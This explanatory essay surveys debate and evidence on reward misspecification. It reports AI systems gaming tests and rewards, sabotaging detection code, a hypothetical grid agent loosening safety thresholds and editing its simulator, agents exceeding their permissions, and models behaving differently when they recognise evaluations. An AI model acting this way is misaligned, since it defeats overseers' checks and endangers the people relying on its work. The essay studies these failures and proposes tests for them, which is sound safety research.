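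Many of the later exploits scored poorly, so patching may have reduced what the model gained even where it did not end the behaviour. The experiment also made persistence more likely than it would be in some real cases. The reward included a bonus for beating the previous best score, which encourages a search for new strategies, and the model could read every patch. A developer who quietly deletes a leaked answer gives the model less to work around. Simulations and language models produced the rules, the outcomes and the judgements about what counts as the same loophole, although the judge agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 sampled cases.

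*Rubric Dropout* has evidence for both answers. After 600 steps, the largest science model with half its criteria dropped satisfied the training judge about as often as the model with the full rubric (88 against 90 per cent). The stronger judge accepted 53 per cent of its criteria, against 46 per cent for the full-rubric model. False credit therefore fell without a matching rise elsewhere on the benchmark, and no type of criterion the researchers tracked got worse.

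When training dropped 30 per cent of the criteria, the four-billion-parameter medical model's overall score hardly changed, at 43.7 per cent compared with 43.4. But the model met more of the criteria about communication, up from 33.7 to 37.0 per cent, and fewer of those about taking account of the patient's context, down from 34.0 to 26.7 per cent. This shift may be noise, since it comes from a single run, but the overall score alone would not have shown it.

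## Where do optimists and pessimists about goal specification disagree?

A patch can close one loophole without removing the incentive behind it, and researchers disagree about how much this matters as models become more capable. Pessimists expect a capable model to sacrifice whatever its objective leaves out. Optimists expect training on human writing to have already taught the model to value much of what the objective omits, and they expect people to catch the remaining problems while they are small.

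### Who holds which view

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold the most pessimistic view. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (quoted in *IABIED Book Review*). The fourth chapter is titled "You Don't Get What You Train For", and the book's online *Resources for Chapter 4* lists the questions behind it, such as why an AI trained to be helpful would want the wrong things and why further training wouldn't remove those wants. Their main analogy is evolution, which selected people for having children and produced people who use contraception.

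Marklund and colleagues are pessimistic because they think the objective a designer gives an agent will be unsafe. They assume the agent pursues that objective, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce some other goal, even from a good objective. An argument can therefore succeed against one of these views without weakening the other.

Among the optimists, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope stress in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control* that developers can adjust a model's internal parameters directly and run as many controlled experiments as they like, which no employer can do with an employee. *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, a critical reply by Steven Byrnes, reports that Belrose and Pope put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1 per cent. In Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*, Pope puts the probability of "pure AI doom" below 1 per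 cent.

Alex Turner, who devised the side-effect penalty tested in SafeLife, disputes that trained models seek reward. He argues that reward strengthens whatever computations came before it, so a robot rewarded for picking up rubbish may come to care about rubbish or tidy rooms and not about the reward itself. Turner has since become less sure of this for language models, because they are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins and so could already have computations about reward for it to strengthen.

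The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put less weight on models' goals. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect advanced AI to spread slowly, and they expect ordinary safeguards, such as monitoring and restricted access, to contain it. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes several of their claims, including that people can control such systems well enough without first giving them the right goals.

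Other researchers take positions in between. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* accepts that the concern about strange motives has "real force" but finds it less worrying than Yudkowsky and Soares do, especially for systems of intermediate ability. Its main reason is that developers don't need to build systems that pursue long-term outcomes. Paul Christiano has compared training to selective breeding instead of evolution. He imagines the smartest friendly people carefully breeding humans for friendliness, and thinks this would plausibly break down only once the humans being bred were far more capable than people are now.

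### How much information would a safe objective need?

Marklund and colleagues offer the most precise argument for pessimism. Their Theorem 1 gives a minimum for the information that a fixed objective must contain about what people want if a fully capable agent is to pursue it safely. It applies to objectives that score only outcomes, whatever actions led to them. In slightly simplified notation, the minimum is

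I ≥ D(V ‖ q) / p

I is the number of bits of information about the true objective in the proxy. V is the lowest average true value that counts as safe, on a scale where no outcome is worth more than 1. The low baseline q is roughly what people would get if a superintelligent agent maximised an arbitrary objective that nobody had tried to match to their wishes. Marklund and colleagues set it at the average true value of the best such objective plus half a standard deviation. D(V ‖ q) is the KL divergence, here in bits, between two coins that come up heads with probabilities V and q:

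D(V ‖ q) = V log₂(V/q) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − q))

This factor grows as safe outcomes become rarer and therefore harder to pick out.

The other factor, p, is the chance that an agent who knows the world and aims for the most attainable outcome can bring it about. Dividing by p makes the minimum larger because the designer must fix the objective before anyone knows which outcomes will be possible.

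Marklund and colleagues analyse a simplified case in which all outcomes fall at random into 1,000 lists and only the outcomes on one list are possible. The agent learns which list and picks the outcome that the proxy ranks highest on it. For this to be safe half the time, the proxy must rank a safe outcome first on about half of the lists. If 1 per cent of outcomes are safe, the relative entropy D(0.5 ‖ 0.01) is 2.33 bits per list, so the proxy needs at least 2,330 bits.

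Marklund and colleagues' main example is a coding agent for the energy grid, which is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then edits the simulator so its code still passes. A designer who foresaw these changes could rule them out, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

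An outcome in this example is the whole future record of requests, data and logs, which might take terabytes to describe. Any particular record is also very unlikely to be attainable, so a safe objective would need a contingency plan covering perhaps millions or billions of records. They conclude that the full description would be prohibitively long.

How large the total is depends mostly on the low baseline. The table gives the minimum for V = 0.5.

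| Low baseline (q) | If p is one in a million | If p is one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.3 megabytes | 0.3 gigabytes |
| 0.000001 | 1.1 megabytes | 1.1 gigabytes |
| So low that identifying one safe outcome takes a terabyte | 500,000 terabytes | 500 million terabytes |

Covering even a billion contingencies takes less than a gigabyte of data if one outcome in a hundred is good, and developers routinely train on far more than that. The requirement becomes prohibitive only when safe outcomes are extremely rare. They would be that rare if most possible records were meaningless, such as logs of random characters, but a short rule could exclude nearly all of those. The theorem assumes no such rule exists.

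### Do the theorem's assumptions hold?

Theorem 1 assumes that the value of each outcome is independent of the value of every other. Under this assumption, a designer who tells the agent that a blackout on Monday is bad tells it nothing about a blackout on Tuesday. Real preferences are much more regular, and Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation.

Their Theorem 2 relaxes the assumption by grouping outcomes into clusters that the agent knows. Every outcome in a cluster has the same value, and values are independent across clusters. The formula stays the same except that p becomes the chance of attaining any outcome in the most attainable cluster. Marklund and colleagues argue that this barely helps, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. If so, a cluster is as hard to attain as any one of its members.

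This step is questionable for broad clusters. "The grid runs for a year without a blackout and with its safety thresholds intact" covers a vast number of possible records, and a competent operator can nearly always bring about one of them. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.01, the minimum falls to 2.6 bits, and the theorem no longer shows that the task is impractical. A low minimum does not make the objective safe, because the designer still has to supply the right bits and the agent has to group outcomes as people would. Much of the argument therefore depends on whether models already share people's categories.

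The theorem also assumes an agent that knows its environment and picks whichever policy scores highest, however small the advantage. Marklund and colleagues themselves show that a weaker agent, one under limited optimisation pressure, can do good with the same flawed objective. They point out that developers usually stop training early and release a model with fixed parameters, which does not explicitly optimise anything. They leave to future research whether such a model behaves as if it were optimising, along with the study of objectives that people keep updating.

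### Could a model supply the missing attributes itself?

Optimists mainly reply that a language model doesn't start from an arbitrary objective, because it had to learn what people call cruel, careless or helpful in order to predict human writing. Developers can often turn such a model into a reward model by adding one small layer and training it on human comparisons, which suggests that the language model already contained much of the information.

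This matters for Theorem 1 because the proxy could draw on that information as well as on what the designer writes down. A training set of 15 trillion tokens, at about four bytes each, is about 60 terabytes. Only a fraction of this concerns what people value, but even a small fraction exceeds every figure in the first two rows of the table, though it falls far short of those in the last row.

Pessimists reply that an agent can know what people value without caring about it, as a fraudster does. A grid agent that cared about safe electricity would leave the thresholds alone even though its reward didn't include them, while one that only understood people's wishes might predict the engineers' objections and conceal the change. In Wang and Huang's model, caring corresponds to the part of an agent's behaviour that doesn't depend on the evaluation.

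Economists have studied when an agent's own values can make up for a skewed reward. In the working paper *Misaligned Agents*, Chaigneau and Sahuguet (2026) consider a manager who divides a firm's resources between two goals. Profit, for example, may be measured well and environmental performance poorly. The firm then pays more for measured profit, which draws resources away from the environment. They prove that the firm does best to hire a manager who cares more about the poorly measured goal than the firm does.

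If all the quantities involved are equally variable, the manager's ideal preference is

α = a − (ρ₁ − ρ₂) / (3c + k)

Here a is the share of resources that the firm would normally like to give the well-measured goal, and α is the share the manager would choose without incentives. The correlation between measured and real performance is ρ₁ for the well-measured goal and ρ₂ for the other. The cost of departing from the preferred share is c for the manager and k for the firm.

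Suppose the firm wants to give profit a share of 0.6, the correlations are 0.9 and 0.1, and both costs are 1. A manager who shares the firm's preference gives profit 0.73 on average, because the incentives push the decision toward profit. The ideal manager prefers a share of 0.4, which the incentives raise to exactly 0.6. This manager's values cancel the average distortion without the firm having to improve its measure of environmental performance.

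A preference can offset incentives only if they are below a certain strength. If the firm doubled both rates of pay, the same manager would give profit 0.8. The bias also has no value if the manager knows nothing that the firm doesn't, or if the measures are worthless or perfect. The most important difference from AI is that the manager's values stay fixed while the firm pays. Reinforcement learning changes the agent itself, so it may remove the values that were supposed to offset the reward.

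### Does training on rewards preserve these values?

Turner's account suggests that values that played no part in the rewarded behaviour could survive training, since training strengthens that behaviour and has no direct effect on them. A 2024 Anthropic experiment led a model step by step towards editing its own reward function, but the model did so in well under 1 per cent of trials. This is evidence against a general desire for reward, but weaker evidence about displacement, because an agent can neglect what its tests leave out without thinking about reward.

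The best-known evidence of erosion comes from a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. They gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real Anthropic coding environments where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and reasoning about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to help write code to detect reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. Ordinary safety training on chat-style prompts then restored good behaviour in conversation, but misbehaviour persisted in agentic tasks.

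Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable reduced its wider misbehaviour by 75 to 90 per cent, although it still cheated in more than 99 per cent of attempts. Researchers call this mitigation inoculation prompting. Preventing the cheating and making the safety training more varied also helped.

This result supports both sides. Training on a flawed reward damaged attributes far outside the task, which is what pessimists fear. But with the new instruction, most of the damage disappeared, even though the reward was just as flawed. The harm seems to have depended on what cheating implied about the model's character as well as on the score. The researchers had taught the model the cheats and chosen environments where the cheats worked, so the experiment shows that this kind of damage can happen, but not how often.

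Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested whether such repairs remove misbehaviour or only hide it. They built on an earlier finding that a model trained to write insecure code without warning the user may start to praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. In one experiment, they trained models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then asked them questions unrelated to code, such as how to make a quick buck, both normally and with an instruction to answer inside a Python code template.

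| Share of insecure code in training (%) | Model | Misaligned answers, normal questions (%) | Misaligned answers, with code template (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | GPT-4o | Below 0.4 | 22.3 |
| 90 | GPT-4o | Below 0.4 | 25.0 |
| 20 | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1 | 31.2 |
| 90 | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1 | 43.3 |

A developer who asked only normal questions would have concluded that the ordinary conversations had solved the problem. Models trained on up to 10,000 helpful conversations after the insecure code, instead of alongside it, also seemed fine until the prompt resembled code.

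An ordinary topic can trigger misaligned answers. In another experiment, a fifth of the training recipes were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless. After this training, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7 per cent of the time when a user was bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip. Its accuracy on a standard test of truthfulness hadn't changed.

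Inoculation prompting had the same weakness. It prevented misbehaviour in ordinary use, but prompts that resembled the inoculation prompt brought some of it back, even when they had the opposite meaning. The problem was smaller when the model trained on its own outputs or on written reasoning, which is closer to how developers use reinforcement learning. Anthropic also notes that longer training sometimes weakens the method and that developers may struggle to predict which wording will work.

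These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy example answers, so they don't directly measure the effect of rewards. Dubiński and colleagues stress that the repairs may still be worth using, since they reduce misbehaviour even when a trigger is present. But given these results, a model's good behaviour on standard tests is weaker evidence that its values survived training.

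### Do capable models maximise?

Marklund and colleagues' theorem assumes an agent that pursues its objective to the limit. Jeremy Gillen argues that competence pushes agents in that direction. For example, a person who drops everything at the sight of ice cream gets less done, notices this and tries to change. Competent research also requires some long-term goals, so he expects capable agents to become more consistent over time, though he doesn't claim to know when.

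Optimists answer that being consistent about a task is much narrower than maximising one quantity everywhere. The arithmetic of GRPO partly supports them, because the incentive for extra certainty shrinks quickly once a model nearly always passes. Agents' behaviour in 2026 doesn't fit either view well. The agents that attacked Hugging Face kept going after most of them had the correct answer, while the agents that wrote machine-learning papers stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

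### Do learned values generalise?

Yudkowsky and Soares expect that in new situations, values that looked right in training will diverge from what developers intended, as human desires diverged from what evolution favoured once people left the environment in which they evolved. Pope replies that people came to like ice cream because eating it triggered the brain's own reward. He concludes that developers should avoid rewarding behaviour they don't want, which they can do because they choose what to reward.

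That advice is hard to follow with an unreliable verifier, as the false credit in the rubric experiments showed. But the experiments with insecure code show that a model can draw broad conclusions about how to behave from a narrow set of examples. If the same is true of good examples, a modest amount of careful training could protect many attributes that nobody lists. The fishing-trip result suggests, however, that a model can also learn separate characters for separate settings. Optimists and pessimists therefore disagree partly about how broadly a model applies the values it learns, and partly about whether anyone would notice where it stopped applying them.

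### Does complementarity survive at high ability?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a system must perform well in minor roles before anyone gives it an important one. A system that took instructions too literally or lacked common sense would fail in the minor roles and not be given important ones, so common sense contributes to a system's success.

The argument works well for mistakes that come from incompetence. But a more capable system may understand what its examiners want and do it whether or not it cares, so it could pass a test without having the quality the test was meant to measure. The grid agent that edits its simulator is an extreme case. A milder one occurs in coding, where a reusable exploit can replace good work whenever the exploit takes less effort. Greater ability can also make good work easier, and code has become more secure and maintainable as models have improved. Which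 effect is larger probably depends on the task, and neither side has a general argument that settles the question.

### Does oversight keep pace with reach?

Belrose and Pope's case depends on repeated experiments, and Narayanan and Kapoor's on safeguards around the system. Both assume that people will see most failures while they can still correct them. A model that behaved badly only when people couldn't check its work would pass the experiments. Yudkowsky and Soares add that developers can't retrain a superintelligence after it has defeated humanity, so they would get no second attempt after a failure at that level.

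Events in 2026 give the optimists' assumption mixed support. People stopped the agents in the cybersecurity tests, and no lasting catastrophe followed. But Anthropic overlooked its own models' break-ins until OpenAI disclosed a similar case. Automated checks caught far more dangerous commands than human testers did, so oversight can improve along with the models. The optimists' argument requires oversight to improve at least as fast as agents gain access to things that people cannot restore.

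## Which future results would decide between them?

Optimists and pessimists can both explain most of the existing results, so the most useful tests are those for which they predict different results, and they would need to make those predictions in advance. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a report in which the UK's AI Security Institute criticised many tests of scheming, or secret misbehaviour by a model, because they "lack hypotheses and control conditions". Tests of displacement could have the same problem, since people can explain a small fall in quality afterwards as either noise or an early warning.

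Zhang's coding experiment had a published analysis plan, but neither side appears to have published numerical predictions for tests like those below. The predictions given here for each side are therefore inferences from its arguments.

### More criteria with the same training

Researchers could test saturation by varying the length of a rubric. Experts would write 40 criteria for each question, and the researchers would set 10 aside. They would then train copies of one model on 5, 10, 20 or 30 of the others, with the same number of training steps and limit on answer length. For each copy, they would report how much the score on the 10 omitted criteria changed from its level before training.

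Optimists should expect that score to hold steady or improve for every length of rubric, because a model that has learned what a good answer looks like can apply this beyond the list. That result would favour their view. Pessimists should expect the score to fall, and to fall furthest with 30 criteria if longer lists leave less slack. A fair reader who saw that pattern should move towards the pessimists. If the score fell with 5 criteria but not with 30, that would mainly be a reason to write longer rubrics.

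The main confound is answer length. Most criteria in existing rubrics reward an answer for including something, so a longer answer will meet some of the omitted criteria by accident. This could hide a loss of accuracy or concision. The omitted set should therefore contain as many criteria about what to avoid as about what to include. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest related experiments, such as changing the weights of criteria or adding criteria that target specific faults, but have not run them.

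### The direction of unmeasured quality during training

To test complementarity, a developer would save copies of a model throughout training and have experts grade something that the reward omits. This could be how long an engineer takes to make a later change to the model's code, or whether a specialist thinks the conclusions of its research follow from the evidence. The graders should not know which copy produced which work. The developer would then report whether the graded quality rises or falls as the reward rises, separately for early and late training, because quality can improve at first and decline later.

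Optimists should expect the slope to stay positive or flat until training ends, while pessimists should expect it to turn negative late in training, especially on tasks where honest attempts usually fail. A negative late slope in a frontier model would be strong evidence for the pessimists if it appeared in several runs. If the direction were random, six runs would all slope the same way about 3 per cent of the time, so six is a sensible minimum. A developer could save money by repeating only the last stage of training.

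The main confound, as in comparisons between generations of models, is general ability, which can raise measured and unmeasured quality together. A second group of runs, with the omitted attribute included in the reward, can separate the effect of general ability from that of the narrow reward. If the omitted attribute is readability, and it rises by 4 points with the narrow reward and by 10 with the broad one, then the narrow reward caused no displacement, but readability improved by 6 points less than it did with the broad reward.

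Wang and Huang conjecture that, above some level of capability, an agent will start to spend effort on making its work harder to evaluate. More capability could then make the outcome worse. They have only a partial argument for this, but researchers could look for the pattern it implies, a rise in unmeasured quality across generations followed by a fall.

### More tools for the same model

Researchers could run the test that Wang and Huang propose by having one model do the same office tasks with 5, 20 or 80 tools, where the original five are enough for every task. They would measure aspects of quality that the model's evaluation doesn't cover, such as whether records elsewhere in the system stay correct. They should also compare 20 tools that work independently with 20 that pass data to one another, because in the theory most of the problem comes from interactions. Giving tools to a finished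 model is an inexpensive first step, but a fuller test would also train the model with each set of tools while keeping the evaluation budget fixed.

Wang and Huang should expect unevaluated quality to fall as the number of tools grows, and to fall fastest when the tools are linked. Optimists should expect little change as long as the instructions are clear. A fall in unevaluated quality while task completion holds steady would favour Wang and Huang, but finding no fall with 80 linked tools would count heavily against them.

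Their theory also allows a more exact prediction. It gives each attribute a distortion index,

D = λ(r/w) + (1 − λ)

where, as before, w is the attribute's true weight, r is its weight in the evaluation (zero if omitted) and λ is the evaluation's influence on the agent. If λ is 0.5, an attribute rewarded at twice its true weight has an index of 1.5, one rewarded at half its true weight has 0.75, and an omitted one has 0.5. If all attributes are equally easy to improve, those with an index below 1 that the evaluation covers should get less effort than they deserve, and omitted ones should get the least relative to their value. Researchers could publish this ranking before the test. A correct ranking would be more convincing than a general decline, which has many possible causes.

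The main confound is that a long list of tools can make all of a model's work worse. Adding tools irrelevant to every task would show how much of the decline comes from the length of the list alone.

### Errors among the highest scores

To test the condition on reward error, researchers would generate a million outputs, rank them by score and check the true value of 100 from each of the top 1 per cent, the top 0.1 per cent and the top 0.01 per cent. This takes only 300 careful checks. However, choosing the best of a million outputs corresponds to a KL divergence of only about 12.8 nats, and training can go further, so the researchers should repeat the test with copies of the model saved during training.

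Optimists should expect average true value to keep rising, or at least level off, across the range of optimisation that developers use, while pessimists should expect it to start falling within that range, perhaps to below the untrained model's level. The point at which it starts falling matters most, because a decline that appears only far beyond normal training would be little cause for concern. If the checks are pass or fail, a sample of 100 has a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points, so this design can detect only large changes.

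The main confound is the standard against which outputs are checked. If another language model does the checking, it may overrate the same outputs that the reward overrates. Code and mathematics allow stricter checks, but the attributes that are hardest to measure matter less in those fields than in medicine or open-ended research.

### Actions outside the task as permissions widen

To test reach, researchers would give an agent the same tasks with progressively wider access, from its own folder to a whole company's files, then outgoing email, then administrative control. The list of authorised actions would stay the same throughout. Researchers would report the number of actions outside that list per run and count serious ones separately.

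Optimists should expect few such actions at every permission level, while pessimists should expect more as permissions widen, particularly when the agent cannot finish the task by permitted means. A steep rise in serious actions on ordinary tasks would support the pessimists. A low rate with the widest permissions would support the optimists, but only if there are enough runs.

If an agent acts out of scope with probability p in each run, the chance that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−np). This drops to 5 per cent when np is about 3, so after n clean runs researchers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. AISI's incident report covered 122 runs. If all of them had been clean, they would have shown only that the rate was below about 2.5 per cent. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean runs. Even at that rate,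 a product with a million runs a day could have about 100 out-of-scope runs a day.

Comparing two permission levels takes many more runs than setting a bound. The last column of the table gives the number of runs needed at each level for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling, at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

| Rate per run | Clean runs needed to show that the rate is lower | Runs per level needed to detect a doubling from this rate |
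|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 2,300 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 23,500 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 235,000 |

These figures assume that runs are independent. If the 30,000 runs are 100 repeats of 300 tasks, and the agent always behaves the same way on a given task, there are only 300 independent observations and the bound is 1 per cent. Runs are also not independent when agents exchange messages, as they did in the Hugging Face attack.

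### When models recognise a test

The main confound in counting out-of-scope actions is that the agent may detect that it is being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models could tell evaluations from real use. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about a transcript, such as whether the request came from someone who needed the answer. The score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen evaluation transcript as more like a test than a randomly chosen transcript of real use. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models scored from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones.

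This measures ability when asked, and a model might never consider the question by itself. Li and colleagues also assume that models answer honestly. But there is some evidence of recognition without prompting. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites internal signs of it on about 26 per cent of SWE-bench Verified problems, compared with under 1 per cent of real conversations with Claude. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models mentioned it in writing extremely rarely in its tests, and treats this rate as a lower bound.

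Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes work in which researchers altered models' awareness of being tested. Safety-related behaviour changed, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. It also cites an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. A model that recognises a test may behave better because it expects someone to check, or worse because it thinks the situation isn't real.

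A statistical bound can be much weaker if the model recognises tests. Suppose a model recognises 80 per cent of tests and never acts out of scope when it does. Only 6,000 of 30,000 clean runs then provide evidence about its behaviour in real use, so the bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2,000.

Test recognition can also distort measurements made during training. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5's output identified the situation as a test rose from 20 to 80 per cent over training. An apparent improvement in unmeasured quality might partly reflect this change. Researchers could reduce the problem by grading real work, with users' consent, and by reporting how often the model recognises each test.

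### Detection speed and exploitation speed

Whether people can correct a flawed reward in time depends on how quickly the model learns to exploit the flaw and how quickly people notice and fix it. To compare these speeds, a developer could plant known flaws in the training tasks of a model it will not release, without telling the staff who monitor the run. For each flaw, the developer would record the training step at which the model first earns reward by exploiting it, the step at which the exploit accounts for a tenth of rewarded attempts, and the step at which the staff notice and fix it.

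Optimists should expect staff to fix most flaws before exploits reach a tenth of rewarded attempts, and to keep doing so as models improve. Pessimists should expect exploits to spread faster in each generation and repairs to fall behind. The trend across generations should therefore be stronger evidence than the result for any one model.

The main confound in records from ordinary training is that they omit exploits nobody has found. Suppose a model exploits 20 flaws and staff find 12 of them, the first after 10 steps, the second after 20, and so on up to 120. The median for those 12 is 65 steps, but if the other 8 would each take more than 120 steps to find, the median for all 20 is 105. Planting flaws solves this problem because the developer knows how many there are, although planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones.

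Mahmoud and colleagues propose a possible warning sign that doesn't require a stronger judge. They have the model write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then compare how likely the model is to write those answers with and without the rubric. A shrinking gap between the two probabilities suggests that the model is learning what the rubric requires. In all four training runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of when the reference judges' scores peaked. The weak verifiers' own scores gave no such signal, and kept rising until the end of training or close to it.

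This alarm can warn a developer that a model has stopped learning the rubric, but not that the rubric omits something important. With the strong verifier, the gap kept shrinking to the end of training, even though judges without a rubric preferred the original medical model.

### Judges with the same blind spots

Most of these tests would rely on language models for at least some of the grading. Using several models as judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If three judges each miss a certain kind of error 20 per cent of the time, all three miss it only 0.8 per cent of the time when their misses are independent. If they always miss the same cases, all three miss it 20 per cent of the time, and their agreement makes the result look more reliable than it is. Mahmoud and colleagues chose judges from three companies for this reason but could not rule out shared failures.

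AI analysis of long records has similar weaknesses. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, wrote that the AI agents' analyses were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Researchers can measure these weaknesses by adding known errors to the material and having experts grade a random sample. The sample should include cases where all the judges agree, since a shared mistake would cause no disagreement.

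### Where the data could come from

Outside researchers can already vary rubrics and tools by using open models or paying for access to closed ones. But only developers can provide the records needed to follow a frontier training run or determine when its exploits were discovered.

The most promising existing arrangement is at Anthropic. In October 2026 the company gave six METR employees access comparable to that of its own risk assessment staff, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. Anthropic can remove information in narrow, agreed categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers still need the company's approval to publish.

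Earlier outside reviews had less information. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied entirely on the company's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing. A review by METR (2026) shows why evaluators need direct measurements. METR concluded that Anthropic's survey on model use provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of the sample size and the framing of the questions.

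METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Another METR publication describes a three-week attempt to defeat the systems that monitor agents inside Anthropic. The attempt found several new weaknesses, as did the later review at OpenAI. These are the closest existing exercises to a test of detection, but they don't measure how quickly a model in training would find the same weaknesses.

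OpenAI has signed agreements for similar work, but there are no findings yet. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors may receive saved copies of models, source code and training data, depending on what each assessment needs. METR will focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, so its work is the most relevant to reward error and the speed of exploits. The stated aims concern alignment and safeguards, so the assessors may not measure ordinary losses such as less readable code.

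Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's programme but says it does not meet Sam Altman's pledge of employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the pledge. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons such as security or intellectual property, and can choose which employees Apollo speaks to.

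Other sources of data depend on companies' goodwill. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the White House accord's pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, but the accord is voluntary. Companies can also refuse government testing. Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. Some contracts bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

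Investigations after incidents could provide some of the missing history. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes a METR proposal to examine transcripts, interview employees and study the training conditions that may have encouraged the behaviour. Legal action might also make records public. ITPro reports that California has sued OpenAI, citing 80 incidents that the state says showed a loss of control.

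Results from all six tests would fit well in safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system or a training run is safe enough to go ahead. No developer appears to be required to publish one before a large training run. Li and colleagues add that a safety case built on benchmarks that models easily recognise must allow for the possibility that the models behave differently in real use.
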